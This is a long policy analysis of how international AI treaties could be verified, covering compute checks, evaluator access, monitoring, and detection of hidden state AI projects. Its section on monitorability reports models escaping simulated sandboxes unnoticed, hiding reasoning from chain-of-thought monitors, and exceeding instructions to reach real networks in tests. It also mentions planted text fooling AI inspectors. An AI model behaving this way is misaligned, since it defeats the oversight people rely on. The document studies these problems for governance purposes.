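A company usually has to buy its AI chips from somebody else, so inspectors could ask the manufacturer how fast they are, but a government can have its own chips made and tell the manufacturer what to say. If the chips are 30% faster than declared, the government has undeclared computing capacity. Inspectors could compare the chips with known ones, or take a few apart and scan the circuits layer by layer. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering the visible layout, so scanning has limits.

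Cankaya proposes repeating runs on the host's chips without having to trust those chips. A small, simple computer belonging to the inspectors gives the host's chip the inputs but withholds the result the ministry claimed, so a rigged chip can't just return the expected answer and has to do the work. The small computer then compares the chip's result with the ministry's, a task simple enough that engineers can check the computer's design mathematically.

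The ministry's security officers, in turn, would see a foreign tap on a classified network as a possible spying device, and they may have a standing rule against connecting one. The gateway design tries to meet this objection with optical splitters, which send part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre and have no electronics that anyone could reprogram. One splitter would give the ministry a copy of everything the inspectors' device sent out, so that it could recalculate the hashes and look for anything extra. The ministry would also retransmit the signal through its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the light or its timing. A second splitter would let the inspectors confirm that the ministry had passed on the hashes unchanged.

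The gateway would normally have access to unencrypted traffic inside the building, which a weapons laboratory would be very unlikely to allow. Cankaya and colleagues propose instead that the tap record encrypted traffic and the host store the keys. The host would use the keys only later, inside the sealed facility, to decrypt the segments that inspectors had picked. Since a host could hide messages in keys it chose itself, each side would contribute a random number to every key and commit to it before seeing the other's. No government is known to have approved such a device for a classified network.

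Another proposal, from Baker and colleagues, is for both sides to agree on a simple, open design for the equipment and perhaps develop it together. The host could then scan every device and dismantle a random few. Nuclear researchers tried something similar with CIVET, a system that measured radiation from a warhead, analysed it with jointly developed software and showed inspectors only a pass or a fail. But Cankaya says three decades of such work produced nothing both sides could trust beyond extremely simple chips. Computers that can repeat part of a frontier training run are far more complicated than a radiation detector.

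Cankaya therefore recommends that each side bring its own machines. The sealed facility would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party, all receiving the same data. An answer would leave the facility only if all three clusters produced it. The facility might fit in three racks inside the host's building, so secret data would never leave the site, even encrypted. A machine rigged to leak data could still reveal one bit each time it produced a mismatch, so the parties would have to set a limit on mismatches and investigate when it was reached.

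The ministry would probably also want to destroy the inspectors' machines after use, so that no foreigner could take away a memory chip containing its secrets. Destruction would not help if a machine had already transmitted them. It would also remove the evidence inspectors would need if they suspected the ministry of tampering, so both sides would have to examine the machines first. A cheaper option is to overwrite the memory with random data and then request the contents of random locations, which a machine can return correctly only if it stored the new data. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. Amodo Design, the engineering company that supplied the hardware for the H200 test, has published early experiments, but nobody has shown that the method would stop a determined government from keeping a copy.

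Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually remove the need for a shared facility. The host's own computers would produce a short file showing that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing the data. One existing system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than the largest models. This is slow, but the host would need to prove only a sample of requests. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could make about 11,000 proofs a day for a model of that size. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the day's requests broke the rules. Standard versions of these proofs require the host to disclose the model's architecture, which a weapons laboratory may regard as secret.

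All these schemes depend on monitoring the building. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, of everyone who enters and which devices they touch, and of radio signals and sound from the servers. A ministry might let foreigners receive meaningless strings of characters but still refuse to let them monitor the people who visit its weapons computers.

### Limits on training size and limits on use

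Treaty negotiators could spare inspectors much of this trouble by choosing rules that are easier to check. The easiest is a cap on the number of chips a state may own, which inspectors can verify without network taps or repeat runs.

A limit on the size of training runs takes more work to check, but a violation is hard to confine to a small part of the record. At a site with 12,000 chips, a run of 10^26 operations would use about two-thirds of a year's capacity. If the ministry disguised the run as other work, checking three random segments of the record would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false segment, provided each segment covered the same amount of chip time.

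The ministry could keep some work completely secret. If the treaty let it withhold a tenth of its chip time from checks, that would be only 1.5 × 10^25 operations a year. But seven such sites could together exceed the limit, so the treaty would have to cap withheld computing for the whole country. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state trying to evade a ban would probably spread its training over many sites.

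They also describe a physical check on training size that reveals no code. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry the questions and answers of ordinary inference, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when training a model together. One group working alone for a year could perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 2% of the limit. The check would become less reliable if developers found ways to train with less communication between chips. Another idea is to allow only inference chips at some sites, but MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work cautions that a determined state might manage to train models on the inference chips now on sale.

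Rules on use are much harder to check because a forbidden use can take up very little chip time. Suppose the treaty bans tuning models for nuclear weapons design, and the ministry spends one week doing it on 400 of its chips. That is about 0.06% of the year's chip time. Three hundred checks would have less than an 18% chance of landing on it, and inspectors would need nearly 4,700 for a 95% chance.

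The facility would then have to identify the kind of work being done. A computer can count operations without examining their content, but it has to read the training data or the conversation to tell weapons design from civilian physics. Cankaya suggests that AI systems could read this material and return only a fixed verdict such as true, false or unsure. The host might plant text in the records to trick the AI inspector into approving them, and nobody yet knows how well such inspectors would resist. The treaty also could not safely let the ministry withhold a tenth of its work, because the ministry would put the week of forbidden work in that tenth.

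## Judging whether a secret model is safe

Even if every check on the ministry's data centre succeeds, and inspectors confirm that it has 12,000 chips and has trained no model with more than 10^26 operations, they still won't know whether the ministry's model is dangerous. Two models trained with the same computing power can behave very differently, and a week of tuning on a few hundred chips can remove a model's refusals. Inspectors also can't learn from a chip count how the ministry runs the model, for example whether it lets software agents work unsupervised.

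Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests companies' models. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. An auditor has to run the model and see the developer's test results, including the bad ones. Monitoring depends on records of what the model did. An investigator needs the incident records and interviews with the people who run the model, because a log can show that somebody overrode an alarm but not why.

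### Levels of access

Outside evaluators can get anything from a single document to free use of the laboratory. Each level of access in this table includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written report | The developer's own account of its tests and safeguards | The account may leave things out |
| Report with evidence | Internal documents, written answers and staff interviews | The developer chooses the documents |
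| Testing from outside | The chance to run new tests on the model, often with its safeguards off | The developer may use a different version |
| Staff-like access | A desk, a work computer and the developer's internal tools | The developer can end the arrangement |
| Unrestricted testing on site | The weights, the full logs and permission to retrain the model | The model may behave better when it recognises a test |

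The number of test runs matters as well. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had gone beyond its instructions during a hacking exercise in which AISI had given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that this happened in nine of 43 runs, and that the model's actions affected real people and organisations. At that rate, an evaluator with only ten runs would have a 90% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once:

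1 − (34/43)^10 ≈ 0.90

If a model misbehaved in one in every thousand runs, ten runs would have a 1% chance of showing it. A ministry that allowed foreign visitors a short demonstration would therefore reveal almost nothing about rare behaviour.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The best available evidence on how useful each level of access is comes from companies, because several have cooperated. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has worked with Anthropic at most of these levels. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff.

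A later review relied on less information, which makes it closer to what a defence ministry might allow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of a report that Anthropic wrote in August 2026. In that report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review, but did neither.

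METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

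One reason to doubt the methods is that a model may notice when it is being tested. METR (2026) raised this concern in March about an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as a limitation, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

The argument that a model is too limited to be dangerous will also stop working as models improve, and it is harder to make for a secret model. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and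 because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. A model that never left a classified network would have no public users, so a lack of public reports would not be evidence of what it could or couldn't do.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto what they publish but can require redactions.

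The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can check only some of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe what kind of evidence was missing.

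A weapons laboratory would redact more, and other governments would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature for a related reason. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor has no standard to audit against. Cotra is writing about companies, but the problem is worse between rival states, since each would suspect the other's experts of bias. A treaty would need to set the tests and the passing marks before anyone saw a result.

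### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reads an AI agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works through a problem before acting. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

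AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical paper behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, gives the main figures.

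AISI measured how much models can work out without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can't catch reasoning that never appears there. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of the chain of thought when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often they do this without being told.

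In another experiment, AISI instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of its runs. If refusals were equally common in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed complicated steps.

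The refusals are a reason for extra concern about state projects, because a laboratory that wants help with weapons or hacking has a reason to train its model to refuse less. The share of undetected escapes could then approach the higher figure. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports that models can get better at controlling what their reasoning shows when they are trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and reward, or on text that other models wrote. A laboratory that tuned a purchased model with either method would need to test its monitors again rather than rely on tests done before the purchase.

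AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But the trend reduces what a foreign evaluator could learn from a ministry's records. Five years of clean logs might mean that the model behaved well or that the monitor missed misbehaviour, and an evaluator would have little chance of telling which without testing the model and the monitor together.

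### Who could test a classified model

National institutes have the most experience. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of official testing of leading models' abilities in computer security, biology, chemistry and autonomous work. The UK's AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers. It names the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence as a partner, which is apparently the new name of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Both bodies work with companies largely by agreement. To test a model at a weapons laboratory, either would need staff with the right clearances and an order from someone the laboratory must obey.

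The United States can already test models in secret with the NSA's classified benchmarks. Under the June 2026 order, these are meant for companies' models, but the agency could also run them on the models that NNSA has tuned for nuclear work. This would be fairly easy because the testers already handle secrets. But it would do little to reassure Beijing, because the NSA also uses frontier models for its own operations and reports to the same president as the weapons laboratories.

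*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Whether or not this criticism of METR is fair, it applies more strongly to a government that examines itself. METR can at least publish its disagreement with Anthropic, while an official who disclosed a classified test result could go to prison.

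AISI's response to the Mythos 5 incident is the best evidence that a government body can report its own failure. It published what had gone wrong and stopped its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. By October AISI could resume most of its work. But AISI is a civilian institute whose job is to find problems, and a defence ministry that has built a model and depends on it has more to lose from a bad result.

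A joint team of cleared experts from several countries would be more independent. AISI already has agreements to work with Germany and with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and the United States and Britain have shared secret nuclear weapons information under a treaty since 1958. Los Alamos could therefore conceivably admit cleared British evaluators, but not Chinese ones, and a team drawn only from American allies would convince only those allies. Rival companies have accepted a shared examiner, METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. But those companies were not preparing to fight one another, and they already knew roughly what their rivals' models could do.

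### Test results as military secrets

A score on a hacking test measures both how dangerous a model would be if it escaped and how useful it would be in an attack. If a ministry reported that its model could break into a well-defended network in most attempts, rivals would learn how strong its cyber forces were. Even the choice of test can reveal what the ministry is working on.

One remedy is to run an agreed set of tests on the ministry's own computers, or in a sealed facility like those proposed for checking workloads, and release only whether the model passed. This works best for tests of control, such as whether the model stays inside its sandbox, whether operators can shut it down and how often a monitor catches planted misbehaviour. A rival would learn little of military use from a good score on these.

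METR relied mainly on evidence about capability, which a ministry might conceal. Nobody outside could then argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the case for safety would have to rest on safeguards and alignment, where METR found Anthropic's evidence insufficient. The ministry could give up some secrecy and report that the model falls below an agreed danger level. For a model above that level, other governments would have to assume high capability and demand correspondingly better evidence of control.

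### Incident reports

Incident reporting is much less demanding for a state than testing. A ministry would tell other governments when its model had reached external networks, harmed someone or evaded its operators. The first notice could give just the date, the systems affected, whether the model was still running and whom to call. The United States and China could exchange such notices without letting in each other's inspectors.

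Governments can be slow to learn of an AI incident even when a company is responsible. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Unlike OpenAI, a foreign weapons laboratory has no Australian customers to keep or Australian regulators to answer to, and it would probably have to ask its security service before telling anyone.

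A developer also can't report what it hasn't noticed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth case, from January, and Anthropic came across them only in August while gathering material for METR. In all four cases the testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. A laboratory that trusts its closed network could make the same mistake.

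A deadline that runs from the discovery of an incident would not have helped with the January case, because it was not discovered until August. An agreement would also need to make developers search their records regularly. Anthropic's later search shows that this is feasible on a large scale. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The company found no further cases as serious as the first four. A ministry could run a similar search inside its own network without showing transcripts to foreigners, but other governments would have to take its word for the result. They would have the best chance of catching a false report if the incident had damaged computers outside the ministry, because the victims would have their own records.

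## Detecting state AI projects that have not been declared

Inspectors can check chips, records and test results only at sites they know about. If a government declares one data centre and hides another, outsiders have to look for signs of the hidden one, such as building work, heat, electricity use, purchases and reports from people who know about it.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect secret AI training or data centres. The first five in the table are forms of national technical means, which a state can use without the suspect's permission. The next three require inspectors to enter a site, and the last two require special features in the chips. The middle column lists evasion techniques from the paper, most of which a company could use too. The right-hand column adds evasion techniques that only a government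 could use.

| Method | How to evade it | What a state can also do |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water | Build on a military base and close the airspace |
| Whistleblowers | Keep the staff small and secretive | Imprison people who talk |
| Energy monitoring | Disguise the power use, or build inside a power station | Use a military reactor and withhold grid records |
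| Customs data | Make chips locally, or use older ones | Falsify its own customs records |
| Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies | Pay from a classified budget |
| Data centre inspections | Hide hardware or doctor the logs | Refuse entry |
| Chip factory inspections | Hide production capacity | Own the factory |
| AI developer inspections | Hide code, or work in a body not registered as a developer | Put the work inside an army or spy agency |
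| Chip location tracking | Alter the chip or fake its location | Order a domestic chip maker to help |
| Chip-based reporting | Alter the chip's built-in software, or spread out the training | Demand the software keys from the maker |

### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI infrastructure from public sources. Its *Methodology* explains how the group recognises an AI data centre from above, by looking for cooling units outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. The group then estimates the site's power from the size and number of the cooling fans. This estimate is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

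The biggest AI data centers are very hard to hide because they need so much power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for computing. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had about 946 MW. Both figures exceed the average power draw of the city of San Diego, which is about 800 MW.

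Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 170 MW of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. Satellite images show builders clearing the land in October 2023. The coloured smears that moving fan blades leave in satellite images indicated that the first building was running by June 2025, as did water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside.

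The large site at Horinger was under construction in plain view for 20 months, but nobody was trying to hide it, since construction began after an official ceremony. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news, social media or existing databases, then uses building permits and satellite images to work out the details. A government can avoid announcing its own project and keep the permits secret. Even though most sites aren't hidden, Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

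Smaller sites are much harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that outsiders can still detect most facilities of about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 MW, if nobody is trying to hide them. Such a facility needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. If a state actively conceals its project, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

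The 10 MW figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, 10,000 chips is a worrying number because, at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for Venado, they could reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 290 days.

Infrared images can reveal heat from an ordinary-looking building, unless the heat is released elsewhere. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that thermal sensors would probably miss a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, except in calm, shallow water. Satellites would have a better chance of detecting it during construction, because few countries and ships could do the work. The hull would require skills similar to those used to build full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can make, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships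 can lay the power cables.

Maintenance would be the main problem for an underwater site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and many common repairs need a person to reseat a part by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a state to prefer an underground site or one disguised as a factory.

### Electricity

AI training draws nearly constant power day and night, whereas most offices and shops use less at night. An analyst with grid records could search for that pattern, but would also find smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, so a constant load of that size justifies only a closer look.

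*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers a more careful evader, who puts the chips behind the electricity meter of a larger host. It treats any site as a possible host if its average load is more than five times that of the hidden chips, so a smelter drawing 50 MW could conceal nearly 10 MW of computing. A company would need the smelter's owner to cooperate and keep quiet, but a government might own the smelter.

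A government could also power an undeclared project off the grid, for example with a military reactor. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. The site would still release heat, so infrared imaging might detect it even if grid analysis could not.

### Chip and money trails

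Advanced chips come from very few factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all the advanced logic chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that analysts could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million untraced. That number is a very rough ceiling on the size of the largest cluster a state could have hidden so far.

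Trade records leave large gaps, as American export controls have shown. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide partly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities catch; Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%. The smugglers were mostly commercial middlemen breaking the exporting country's law. A state evading a treaty could give shipments official cover, or avoid import records by buying from a domestic manufacturer.

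Financial intelligence has a similar weakness. Banks report suspicious payments, and a company that spends billions on chips usually has to answer to investors and auditors, but a government could hide the same spending in a classified budget. The United States publishes the total of its intelligence budget, roughly $100 billion a year, but not what the money buys. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Horinger at $6.4 billion. Spread over three years, the cost of a similar site would be about 2% of the annual intelligence budget.

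Tracing payments is more useful against a state that has to buy its hardware abroad. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that an illicit training run of 10^26 operations, spread over many sites, would cost several billion dollars. Foreign suppliers of that much hardware would have their own records of the sales.

### Missing researchers and intercepted messages

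In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin to warn of an American bomb. An analyst today could look for AI researchers who stop publishing, leave their companies or move to a town near a weapons laboratory.

This signal is weaker for AI than it was for fission because frontier companies already keep much of their research secret. An engineer can also work on a state project without changing employer, as Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA do. Baker and colleagues add that AI systems may take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people whose movements could reveal a project.

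Cyber intelligence could reveal more than any of the outside signals. A spy agency that broke into a ministry's network might find purchase orders, training records or the model itself. Companies' networks are easier to enter than a weapons laboratory's because they serve customers and remote staff, while the laboratory can keep its machines off the internet. But the laboratory's suppliers and builders will probably still use ordinary email.

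Baker and colleagues would leave the search for undeclared projects to national intelligence agencies, because few governments would authorise an international body to spy on them. They suggest that smaller countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. Those countries would have to take accusations largely on trust, because an agency that finds a real AI project may keep its evidence secret. The accusations could also be wrong, as in 2003, when the United States told the UN Security Council about Iraqi weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

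### Whistleblowers, interviews and secrecy laws

Baker and colleagues treat information from people as layers of verification in their own right and satellite images as a supplement, since a large project needs many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google's first Gemini paper lists 1,254. Builders, electricians, suppliers and finance staff could also reveal an undeclared site.

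Suppose each of 287 people had a 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be:

1 − 0.995^287 ≈ 0.76

If each person who knew about a secret AI project independently had a 0.5% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be 14% with 30 people and higher with a larger team. A careful state would therefore keep the team small and tell most workers nothing about the project's purpose. The 0.5% figure is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real rate for secret AI projects.

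Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so their employer couldn't tell who had talked. Each visitor could read the parts of the state's declaration that relate to their job and say whether those parts were true. A technician who knew nothing about the treaty could still mention that a hall listed as empty was full of servers.

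Interviews might also catch people who don't mean to disclose anything, because a group that has agreed on a false story may give inconsistent answers. Both methods work best with staff whom the state has identified. A government with a hidden laboratory would leave the laboratory's employees off its staff list, though inspectors could search old research papers and social media for people missing from the list.

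An engineer whose name was not on the list would have to approach the inspectors or a foreign government alone, and could have less legal protection than someone reporting a company. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. American intelligence staff are legally protected when they go to an inspector general or to Congress, but not when they take classified information to a foreign body. Under American law, giving defence secrets to a foreign government can bring life imprisonment or, in some cases, death, and China's criminal law allows similar penalties.

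Whistleblowers on secret state projects risk severe punishment. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs and details of the country's secret weapons work. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Outsiders learned much more from his disclosure than they had from satellites, but few people would risk the same treatment to report a breach of an AI treaty.

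A treaty could require each member to exempt reports to the inspectorate from its secrecy laws. Baker and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers disclose only information that answers agreed questions, and no model files. A government might accept a rule that let an engineer report extra chips but not describe the weapon they were for. The engineer would still depend on that government's courts to honour the exemption. Baker and colleagues also suggest offering asylum, which would help only whistleblowers who could leave the country and might not protect relatives they left behind.

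### Combining weak signals

Wasil and colleagues compare their methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. Suppose satellites, power records and whistleblowers each have a 30% chance of exposing a project. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.66, or about 66%

The signals of an undeclared project are unlikely to be independent, because one decision can hide several of them. For example, a laboratory inside a mountain, with its own reactor and a staff of soldiers, is hard to photograph, draws no power from the grid and employs few people who might talk.

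Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, so that each signal catches 50% of them, and half are disciplined, so that each signal catches 10% of them. Each signal then catches 30% of all secret projects on average. Three signals together would catch about 88% of the careless projects but only 27% of the disciplined ones, or 57% overall. If the signals always succeeded or failed together, three would catch 30% overall, the same as one.

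Hiding from one detection method can also make another more likely to work. As Baker and colleagues point out, a state that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience, whose staff could reveal the project.

Additional signals also bring more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flagged 2% of innocent sites, again independently, together they would flag about 59 of every 1,000. Inspectors looking for one secret project would have to investigate dozens of ordinary factories and data centres.

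A state may give up on cheating long before detection is certain. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* uses a standard rule from game theory, under which a rational state cheats only if:

chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain

If the chance of being caught is 66%, a penalty worth just over half the gain is enough to deter cheating. If the chance is 27%, the penalty has to be about 2.7 times the gain. A government that believes a secret model would decide a war may not be deterred by any penalty.

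### Four cases that outside signals could miss

A declared military site is a good place to hide a training run. Its cooling towers, power lines and guards attract no suspicion because everyone knows it has computers. A hidden 10 MW hall would add only 1% to the power demand of a site the size of New Carlisle, far less than the error in Epoch AI's estimates. Outsiders might detect the run by sampling the site's records if the state let them. Otherwise, they would depend on spies and on staff with security clearances, who face the harshest penalties for talking. A company would find it harder to hide a run at a commercial data centre, where customers and outside contractors come and go.

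A state could instead spread the training over many small sites. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^27 operations within two years would take about 40,000 H100s. These could be split among 20 sites that each hold 2,048 chips and draw about 2 MW, or among roughly 2,500 sites of 16 chips. Slow connections between sites would raise these numbers. In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI admits that its proposed treaty left a loophole for distributed training, because it required registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI has added a limit on memory, which it calculates would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites.

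MIRI concludes that an operation spread across tens of thousands of sites would be very unlikely to stay secret, since technicians would have to visit them. This argument is strong for a company but less convincing for a government, which could put the machines in barracks and send soldiers to maintain them. MIRI also assumes that the treaty's members would first find and register nearly all existing chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* concludes more cautiously that no single tool would defeat a determined state, though a combination could still expose one.

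A state that stole a finished model would not have to train one. Twenty-five H100s have enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model and would draw about 25 kilowatts, much less than many commercial buildings. Satellites and grid records would be useless for finding them, and the company that lost the file would have the best chance of detecting the theft. If its security staff noticed the copying, they could warn their own government, but they might not be able to prove which state was responsible.

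Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needed 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking or the monitoring of declared sites does.

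A small hidden project would still be at a disadvantage in an open race. Epoch AI (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will grow to the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s, 18 times as many as a hidden site with 100,000, and better algorithms would help its users too. The disadvantage would shrink if a treaty stopped the declared sites from training larger models, because a secret project could catch up while everyone else kept to the limit.

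## What happens when a state refuses inspectors or withdraws

Suppose satellite images and a whistleblower both point to a hidden data centre, and its government refuses to admit inspectors. A treaty organisation has no police, so it can only record the refusal and refer the matter to other governments. No AI treaty has faced this yet, but governments have often obstructed nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors, and other governments have responded in ways ranging from taking no action to going to war.

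### From a blocked inspection to the Security Council

According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, IAEA inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. The board then decides whether to make a formal finding of non-compliance. According to Fisher (2023), it should call on the state to remedy the breach, and it must report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state does nothing, the board may cut off nuclear assistance. Such findings are rare. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted six cases in the agency's history.

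The Security Council has much stronger powers. It can order all UN members to impose sanctions and can authorise force. A decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and it fails if any permanent member votes against it. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) lists the permanent members as China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and the United States, the two leaders in frontier AI, therefore both have a veto.

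A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto sanctions or the use of force against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The United States could block sanctions over a model at Los Alamos, and China could do the same for its own laboratories or an ally's. The General Assembly now debates each veto but can't overturn one.

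### Iraq

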